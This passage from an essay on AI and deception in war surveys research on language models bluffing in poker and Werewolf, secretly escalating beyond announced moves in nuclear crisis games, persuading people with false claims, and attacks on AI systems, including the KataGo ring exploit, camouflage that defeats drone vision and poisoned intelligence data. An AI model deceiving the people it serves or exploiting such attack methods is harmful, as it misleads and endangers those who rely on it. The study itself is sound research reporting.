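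The models can also learn to randomise better. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a method that turns a solver's probabilities into written reasoning for language models. The method reduced the average distance between the models' play and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. The distance is the sum of the differences in probability for each action, so a model that bets 70% of the time and checks 30% is 0.2 away from a solver that bets 60% and checks 40%.

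Many other poker results are too noisy to mean much. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played just 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the best score, with a profit of 2.8 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 made 0.1. Luck can easily move an average over 100 hands by a big blind or more per hand, several times the largest loss in the table above.

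Another problem with tournaments between chatbots is that the opponents may be terrible. In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) had six models play 15 matches of 1,000 hands. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands. Its opponents would have lost about half as much by folding every hand. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine chatbots, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, most of the models struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

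Older models showed some ability to profit from weak play. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), an equilibrium program beat every language model in matches of 100 games each, but GPT-4o came out ahead against two of three programs that didn't play an equilibrium strategy. With so few games, this is only weak evidence.

A language model doesn't have to bluff well itself if it can write a program that does. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs, which then played one another at tables of six. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. An army would have no reason to make a model generate random numbers without software, so tests of unaided play probably underrate what a system with ordinary software tools could do.

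### Werewolf, and Diplomacy again

In Werewolf, players have to deceive and detect deception through conversation. In a common version with eight players, two are secretly werewolves. They know each other and kill a villager every night. Everyone talks during the day and votes to expel one player. The villagers win if they expel both wolves, and the wolves win once they make up half of the survivors. One villager, the seer, can secretly check a player's identity each night, and another, the doctor, can try to protect someone.

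In Werewolf, results as a wolf mostly reflect skill at deceiving, and results as a villager reflect skill at detecting deception, so Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates models separately in the two roles. Each pair of the seven models played ten matches. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its matches, which would be 58 out of 60, and was notably good at keeping villagers deceived over several rounds.

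Google DeepMind and Kaggle, another Google company, have since tested newer models on their Game Arena platform, which added Werewolf and two-player poker in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf rankings of 22 January, and that they can notice when a player's votes don't match what the player has said. Kelly works for DeepMind, which makes both models, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

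These rankings compare models only with one another. The blog post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* explains why that is a problem in Mafia, which is essentially the same game. If the conversation helped the wolves, the villagers could ignore it and vote at random, and if it helped the villagers, the wolves could behave exactly as villagers would. Between ideal players, most of the talk would therefore make no difference, apart from how the seer and doctor use their special powers. Crawford's argument about messages between rational enemies leads to the same conclusion. GPT-5 won as a wolf by fooling the other models of its time, partly because those models were easy to fool.

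General models can now also play Diplomacy, though clumsily. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France 20 times against the same opponents, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, a mistake experienced human players seldom make.

The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Although o3 usually built up a large army, the other players stayed on good terms with it. Without conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With conversation, its lead fell to 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kimi-K2 may have negotiated its way out of difficult positions, or o3 may have attacked less to keep its agreements.

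### Persuading people who have no reason to expect lies

Models that deceive one another may still fail to deceive people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

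The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, but the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

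The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages to about 50 words. Normally it answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words. Its conversations normally contained about 37 factual claims on average, and 12 with these limits. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

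False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That matters less for a military deception than for a political campaign, because the deception only has to last until the enemy has moved his troops.

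However, these listeners were not their partner's enemies and had no particular reason to suspect it. They didn't know whether it was a person or an AI, and they lost nothing by being wrong. An intelligence officer reading an enemy's message already assumes that its author wants to mislead him. Thirty-seven claims from such a source may be no more convincing than one, because the same person chose them all.

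The AI's advantage was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the proposal, perhaps partly because they had more room to change their minds. But disagreeing with a policy is different from distrusting the person defending it. The experiments are more relevant to an enemy who hides his identity, for example by posing as an ally's liaison officer. Even then, they don't cover an officer calling his real contact to check, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers. A better test for war would warn listeners that some partners were paid to mislead them, and reward listeners for getting the facts right.

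### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne's study of language models playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers, both sides had reason to expect lies. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total. Twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

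On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose its actual action. Payne ranked the 30 possible actions on a scale from complete surrender (−95), through conventional fighting and tactical nuclear strikes, to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. In the next table, an action matches the announcement or the forecast if it was within 50 points of it.

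| Model | Did what it announced | Went further | Did less | Forecast its rival correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 51% |

When Claude chose mild actions, it had announced them accurately 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation in places, since they discussed their own reputations and how a rival might misread them.

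It is less clear that the false announcements deceived anyone. One part of the paper treats them as a way to influence the rival within the same turn, but according to another, each side saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, after both had acted. If the second description is right, a false announcement could change a model's reputation but couldn't mislead its rival about the move it described, which is the effect military planners want from a deception.

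The paper's most dramatic example has a similar weakness. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 threatened more than it did for 18 turns, and Gemini came to expect restraint. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced a large nuclear campaign and chose it, while Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. A random accident, which the rules allowed for, then turned the campaign into all-out war. GPT-5.2's last announcement was true, and its long record of restraint misled Gemini. But Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this.

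### Seeing the warning and missing the attack

The forecasts are a rough test of how well the models could read each other's intentions. The models got half to two thirds of them right, but a model that expected its rival to repeat its last move might also do well during long quiet stretches. The failures are more informative. Claude's rivals could see the record of its past moves but didn't adapt to its habit of going further than it announced. GPT-5.2 noticed the habit but attributed it to poor self-control.

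Claude made a similar mistake in a game with a 12-turn limit. By turn 11 it was close to total victory. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had not yet acted on its nuclear threats but might do so out of desperation, yet it forecast only a demonstration of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. On Payne's scale, a demonstration scores 250 points and a threat of strategic nuclear attack scores 850, with at least four other actions in between.

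Gemini likewise wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be cover for a real strike, but then forecast a milder action than the one that followed. In these cases the models' forecasts didn't reflect the danger they had described.

The models were also aggressive. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the random accidents. But the rules rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it wasn't restrained in its eight games with a deadline and won six. Its results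 therefore reflect its willingness to escalate more than its skill at deceiving or at detecting deception.

No people played in these games, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have expected the attacks. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people and models more directly by giving national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and couldn't represent how different opponents would behave. The newer models in Payne's games did distinguish between opponents, describing one as a bluffer and another as erratic, which suggests that models have improved at representing opponents. They were still very sensitive to the scenario, as GPT-5.2 showed when it changed its behaviour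 under a deadline.

An enemy could exploit that sensitivity. If a deadline is enough to make a cautious model act recklessly, the enemy might provoke it by making time appear to be running out, without having to deceive it about military forces.

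## Tricks that an AI system has not been prepared for

A deceiver can fool an AI system with a bluff or with an unforeseen trick. A bluff hides which of several known possibilities is true. An unforeseen trick uses something that the system's model of the world leaves out, like the third pass missing from the commander's map.

Suppose an army uses drones with image-recognition software to find enemy supply lorries. If the enemy moves ammunition in delivery vans instead, it is bluffing. Everyone knows that vans can carry ammunition, so the army can estimate how often the enemy does this and search a suitable share of vans. If the enemy paints its lorries so that the software no longer detects a vehicle at all, it is using an unforeseen trick. The software then shows an empty road, and the army's estimate about vans doesn't help it find the lorries.

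Unforeseen tricks are more likely to be a lasting weakness, because neither optimal random play nor self-play prepares a system for a trick that it never considers or tries. A commander can hold back a reserve for surprises, but he can't calculate how large it should be or where to put it.

The best evidence that very capable systems have this weakness comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Both players see the whole board, so hidden information can't explain a Go program's mistakes.

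### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from those suggestions. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

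The researchers trained another program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo:

1. The attacker began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses.
2. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.
3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could try any position on the network but could not see the network's internal settings.
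4. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo or gave KataGo more search.

This training first produced an attacker that exploited a technicality. It tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo could end a game, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

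The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version using 4,096 visits per move. Increasing the search to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the attacker's win rate only to 72% (36 of 50 games). At that setting, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

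The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins only by exploiting a specific weakness, which people can learn to exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

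### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the improved program with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had done more than twice as much of the special practice. They also tested two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker trained for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images. KataGo's developer had suspected that the usual design judges groups of stones piece by piece and so misjudges very large ones.

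Each defence faced attackers that the researchers had trained against it:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special practice, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special practice, to December 2023 | Unwanted gift | 512 | 91% |
| Special practice, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
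| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat the separately trained attacker almost every time by searching more. But every defended program often lost to at least one new attacker, and these attackers took relatively little computing to train. The last attacker in the nine-round series took 26% of the computing used to train its victim, and the separately trained one took less than 5%.

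Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look minor to people, who can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

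Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

Later research has made some progress. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trains systems against attackers that must still pursue a reward of their own, so they can't win by sabotaging a shared task. This made the systems harder to exploit, but the games were small and much simpler than Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a fast way to find situations in which a system fails, without training a new attacker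 for each system. That could help defenders, since finding new attacks was the slowest part of the nine-round defence, but attackers could use it too.

Both teams of Go researchers suggest that the equilibrium methods used for poker and Stratego might prevent weaknesses like this one, but neither team tested this.

Amateurs avoid the ring trap, so it can't be a hard limit on what intelligence can achieve. But greater skill at Go did surprisingly little to reduce the handicap.

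### Could an enemy in war rehearse like this?

The attacker had advantages that an enemy in war seldom gets. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, of work by a single graphics processor, and the version of KataGo it trained against never changed. Armies rarely fight the same battle twice, and they don't give the enemy a copy of their software to practice against. Ordinary encounters with a system might not reveal such a weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the ring trick before they found it.

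However, a trick may be easy to use even if it was hard to find. Pelrine needed only the game records to learn this one. The original attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. These rates are low, but they are notable for an attacker that almost any amateur could beat. An enemy could likewise rehearse against a captured drone or a commercial system similar to the one he expects to face, then try whatever worked on the real target.

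The defender can also adapt. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one known attack took little computing. In their nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. A trick may therefore not keep working for months, though it may still work for a single ambush.

How much a trick achieves depends a lot on how soon the defender notices it. A Go program's developer can see that it has lost, but software that misses a painted lorry leaves no record of its mistake, so the army may not find out until the lorry's ammunition has reached the front.

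The comparison with amateurs is also slightly too favorable to people, because nobody has spent six years of computing time looking for tricks that work on one particular human player, with the player's memory erased after every game. Such a search might well find some.

### Striped lorries in Ukraine

In 2026 Russian military vehicles in occupied Ukraine began to carry vivid zebra stripes, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Ukraine was using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, including on roads that civilians also used. One of the drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator selects a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it by itself.

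Experts told RFE/RL that the stripes were probably meant to confuse the drones' image recognition. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained that such software learns from labelled pictures to associate colours, textures and patterns with types of vehicle. Russian vehicles are often forest green and marked with a "Z". Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the stripes make them *out of distribution*, or unlike the examples the software was trained on.

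Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then paint a new pattern. They may already have done so, since a later picture shows a truck covered in black and white swirls. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, confirmed only that both sides keep adapting.

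This resembles the contest over KataGo, but the deceiver needs much less for each round, only some paint. Jatho and colleagues reported a similar pattern in image recognition in 2022. A model trained on one kind of distortion, such as rain on the lens, can match or beat people at handling that kind, but doesn't get better at handling others.

The Ukrainians can't solve the problem by loosening the software's criteria for a military vehicle because, as De Cubber points out, software trained to find military buses must not start flagging school buses. The stripes may make the trucks easier for a person to spot, since few civilians would paint a truck that way. If so, the stripes would work best when one operator supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags.

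All of this is expert opinion. Nobody has published figures on whether drones miss striped trucks more often than plain ones. A useful study would compare losses per journey for striped and plain trucks on the same roads.

Evidence about an earlier Russian trick is only slightly better. In 2023, pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of parked Russian aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Moore may have based this on tests, but gave no numbers.

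### Corrupted data and a Chinese ship

A deceiver can corrupt the data behind a decision instead of fooling a camera. He can plant false examples in the data a system learns from, or false reports among those it analyses during the war. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that both will become more tempting as armies rely more on AI to support decisions. The U.S. military, for example, used one such system, Maven, for targeting in its war with Iran. These systems usually work better with more data, so armies have a reason to combine their own secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. But an enemy can plant forged documents or synthetic pictures much more easily in public sources than in a secret archive.

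Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of a Chinese ship that the U.S. military nearly boarded. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

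Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises what CNN's four unnamed sources said had happened:

1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. Military officials treated it like any other report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.
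5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and called the operation off.

According to these sources, the chatbot misled the Americans without an enemy's help, so the incident is evidence of unreliable AI and hasty checking, but not of successful data poisoning. CNN could not determine what the cargo really was or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that false answers are a particular problem with older and cheaper chatbots, so a better model might not have made this mistake.

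The incident still shows how a planted document could do harm. Once the chatbot's answer was in the standard format, its readers had no obvious reason to doubt it. If an enemy had planted a false cargo list in the public sources, the same process could have made it look credible.

A deceiver might also be able to test his tricks in advance. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior U.S. official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a foreign intelligence service could buy access to a similar model and try forged documents on it until one worked.

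Checking the data against more sensors may help less than expected. Jatho and colleagues accept that using several sensors complicates deception, but argue that each new input also gives the deceiver something else to manipulate, and that the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs. They leave open whether extra sensors help on balance. RAND found that combining different kinds of sensors reduces the risk, which is some evidence that extra sensors do help.

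### How easily people are misled

None of this would put AI at a disadvantage if people were just as easy to mislead. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes a late 2025 NATO test of experienced military planners. The planners received accurate reports about a fictional conflict, mixed with misleading AI analysis and a fabricated news video. Under time pressure, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports, believed the video and ordered an attack on a fictional region.

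The planners' task included telling trustworthy AI material from hostile material, so they presumably knew that some of it might be fake. The video still fooled them, even though it was closer to a bluff than to an unforeseen trick.

But this account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fake video and sells software for detecting such fakes. The account doesn't give the number of participants or mention a comparison group that planned the same operation without the video. Some planners might have ordered the attack anyway. No one reported giving the same material to an AI system either, so the experiment can't show whether people or machines are easier to deceive.

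People also make serious mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the site had once been part of a military base, and that American intelligence maps did not show it had long since become a school.

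Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the strike on analysts who missed small changes in satellite pictures, and the article claims AI would probably not have made this error. The Arms Control Association considers AI's role unclear and reports that the school was on an AI-generated target list. On either account, an out-of-date map led to as much damage as a deception could have.

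Putting people in charge of AI doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. Jatho and colleagues recall how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When an officer asked about the airliner's old number, the operator correctly answered that it belonged to a descending fighter, and the crew fired at the airliner.

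A trick that works on one drone will probably work on all drones with the same software, because every copy of an AI system has the same weakness until someone retrains it. Human planners differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool another, and a planner who has been caught by a trick will usually watch for it next time.

An army could buy systems from several developers, as Hill and Blair recommend, and have them check one another, but this protects against unforeseen tricks only if the systems' training differs enough to give them different weaknesses. The ring trick worked on at least six Go programs by different developers, probably because they had all learned in much the same way.

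## What war contains that games leave out

The systems that beat the champions of Stratego and fog-of-war chess knew the rules and the aim, and their opponents could make only legal moves. The systems also practised on fast, exact simulators, where Ataraxos played millions of games, and then played their human opponents 20 times or more. An army going to war has few of these advantages. How much this matters depends on the task, since shooting down a drone is much more like a game than deciding whether to invade a country.

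### Rules, aims and moves

Weapons and tactics change during a war. The political scientist Jon Lindsay points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that even on the static fronts of the First World War, both sides kept changing their weapons and doctrine until the breakthroughs of 1918. A system that had perfectly learned the fighting of 1915 would have been badly out of date by 1918.

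The aim of a war is often unclear too. A Stratego player wins by capturing the flag, but the factions in a government may disagree about what counts as winning. Lindsay notes that armies then tend to measure their own performance instead. In Vietnam, the Americans counted enemy dead. Gallitelli recounts that units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and that a later study by General Douglas Kinnard found only 2% of American commanders thought it an effective measure. An AI system rewarded for such a number would learn to raise it, whether or not that helped win the war.

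No one can list all the possible moves in a war, either. An enemy may use an unforeseen trick or avoid the kind of contest the system was trained for. Lindsay expects opponents of an automated army to drag the war out, attack civilians or fight in regions where the machines are not in use. General language models are less restricted than a Stratego program because they can describe actions that no one has listed, but they still have to find the right one.

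### A war to practise on

Sokota and colleagues' claims about Ataraxos depend on a simulator that carried out millions of moves a second and simulated Stratego without error.

The U.S. Air Force has nothing comparable for war. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war, even on the American side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested that AI might help by imitating commanders and operators. A year earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for wargames in which an AI agent plays every entity.

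Such agents would make rehearsal much easier. But a simulated Chinese general would behave as American designers expect, and China has not recently fought a major regional war that they could use to check those expectations. A system that practised against the simulated general a million times would become very good at beating him, but a real general might behave differently.

Earlier attempts to model war mathematically suggest how hard it is. Gallitelli retells an old Pentagon joke in which officials feed a computer the numbers of ships, tanks and helicopters, ask when they will win in Vietnam, and get the answer "You won in 1965." The American colonel Trevor Dupuy built a combat formula that included surprise, morale and leadership, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in how it calculated an army's effectiveness. Even weapons are hard to simulate. Naval historians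 have long found that firepower does less damage in battle than peacetime tests suggest, so a simulator built on test results will probably overestimate the damage.

An inexact simulator can still be useful. Engineers often train robots in thousands of slightly different simulations, varying properties such as weight and friction, so that the robots can cope with a real world that matches none of the simulations exactly. Armies could vary weather, morale or missile accuracy in the same way. This protects a system against errors in the quantities its designers thought to vary, but not against factors they left out of the simulation.

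The computer scientist David Parnas raised a related problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The software would have to tell missiles from decoys without its designers knowing what either would look like, and the enemy could change both on the day of battle. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Militaries usually make software reliable by repairing it in use. Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

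Parnas was writing about older kinds of AI, but Lindsay thinks the argument still holds. It is most convincing for a system that has to work the first time. In a long war, an army can learn from thousands of drone flights or jamming attempts, as both sides have in Ukraine. These small engagements come closest to meeting the conditions of a game because they have clear aims and happen repeatedly. A decision to start a war or use nuclear weapons meets almost none of those conditions.

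Human commanders lack these conditions too, since they can't practice by fighting a million wars. Without these conditions, an AI system can't learn war by the method that made AI superhuman at Stratego, but it might learn in other ways. Language models, for example, learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of military history.

### Finding the best explanation

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that command requires abductive reasoning, whereas machine learning relies on induction. They think more data or computing power would not remove this difficulty.

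*Induction* draws a general rule from past cases. If eight of the last ten periods of enemy radio silence came just before an attack, the next one probably will too. *Abduction* looks for the explanation that best accounts for the facts, even if nobody has seen them together before. Suppose an enemy division's radios go silent and its engineers strengthen a bridge, but its field bakery keeps baking as much bread as ever. A commander might conclude that the division hasn't left and is preparing to cross the river.

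Hunter and Bowen argue that one kind of reasoning can't replace the other. If they are right, machine learning has a permanent weakness that people don't share.

The argument seems to depend on confusing how a system learns with what it learns to do. Evolution produced people who reason, although evolution itself doesn't reason. Similarly, a system that learns by induction might learn to find explanations if finding them helped it predict or win.

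Two systems described earlier already do something that looks like abduction. The Generals.io program could narrow down the position of a hidden base from the absence of an attack. In Payne's nuclear crises, Gemini suspected that GPT-5.2's false alarms had a purpose, rather than just extending the pattern and expecting another false alarm. Its forecast was still too mild, so it had thought of a good explanation but given it too little weight.

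Hunter and Bowen wrote about narrow AI, before models that reason in written steps became common. A direct test of their claim today would use newly invented deceptions. Researchers could give models and intelligence officers the same reports, one at a time, and record when each first mentioned the true explanation and what probability each gave it.

In their notes, they call undecidability the biggest obstacle. A type of question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a 2019 paper by Alex Churchill and colleagues, which proved that no program can work out who will win from every possible position in the card game Magic: The Gathering. But people can't do that either, and many still play the game well. A player only has to outplay the opponent in the positions that come up.

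### Prediction, data and judgement

Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argue in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* that the difficulty lies in data and judgement. They say that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but that such problems are rare in war.

They think of AI as a tool for prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of an object in a picture. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. In Lindsay's example, a weather program can give the probability of rain, but it can't decide whether someone should take an umbrella, because that depends on how much they mind getting wet. He argues that good data and sound judgement become more valuable as prediction becomes cheaper.

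In his 2023 article, Lindsay adds that both depend on stable institutions. A ride-sharing company can automate its routes because it has standardised maps, records of millions of past trips and a clear idea of what it wants. Laws, technical standards and stable organisations make this possible, but wars tend to break out where shared institutions are weak.

Lindsay then goes through eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed for tasks suited to machine learning. The conditions include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback and a problem that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay finds that war complicates all eight. Tolerance for error seems the easiest to meet, because armies accept that some bombs will miss, but even that condition doesn't hold for nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

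Some of the conditions describe the limits of older systems. One is that the task requires no long chains of reasoning and no common sense, but language models have become much better at both since 2023. Another is that nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision. A language model can write one, although the explanation may not give the real reason for its answer.

The need for judgement is also a weak reason to expect limits on AI's power, because a government can supply that judgement itself. A country that knows what it wants and uses AI to predict events better than its enemy becomes stronger, even if the AI has no goals of its own. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war, but it could do that and also make armies much more powerful.

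Their argument about data is harder to answer. They expect that if AI gets good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem," and they give an example of how a system might then fail. In 2020 an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. Hunter and Bowen report that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the value of this result because the AI had become so used to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

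However, an AI can weaken an enemy even when he avoids it by changing the problem. If drones make the roads too dangerous for lorries, he may start carrying shells on foot at night. The drones' software may not recognise his porters, but he will deliver far fewer shells than before.

Lindsay expects AI to be most promising in logistics, administration and other parts of war that resemble peace. Gallitelli reports that brigades using the American system Maven matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. This result fits Lindsay's theory because targeting relies on databases, standard forms and fixed procedures. It also suggests that the bureaucratic work AI can automate extends beyond logistics and administration to some of the deadliest work in war.

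Lindsay also doubts that winning battles with machines would settle a war. Fighting shows how much each side is willing to suffer, but robots can't show this. An enemy might therefore prolong the war or attack civilians to find out how much the robots' owners can bear. This would limit AI's strategic power even if both sides could see everything, so the limit doesn't depend on deception.

### Plans in seconds

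Researchers have begun to test AI on military planning itself. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a U.S. Army system that gives a language model excerpts from military doctrine and a mission in words and pictures. Within seconds, the system proposes a course of action, the military term for a plan a commander can choose, and revises it when the commander comments. The Army's researchers compared the system with a human expert and other learning systems in a military version of StarCraft II.

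According to Gallitelli, the test of COA-GPT gave a plan 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground, and deducted 10 for losing a unit or retreating. It also counted casualties on each side. He objects that this scoring repeats the mistake of the Vietnam body count, and that the system assumes it knows the exact position of every unit. The Army could change the scoring, but because of that assumption, the test didn't measure how COA-GPT would handle deception.

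The Air Force has run a larger series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. In May 2026, a related trial called MASH combined tools for three steps of that work.

| Trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, June 2025 | Decisions seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
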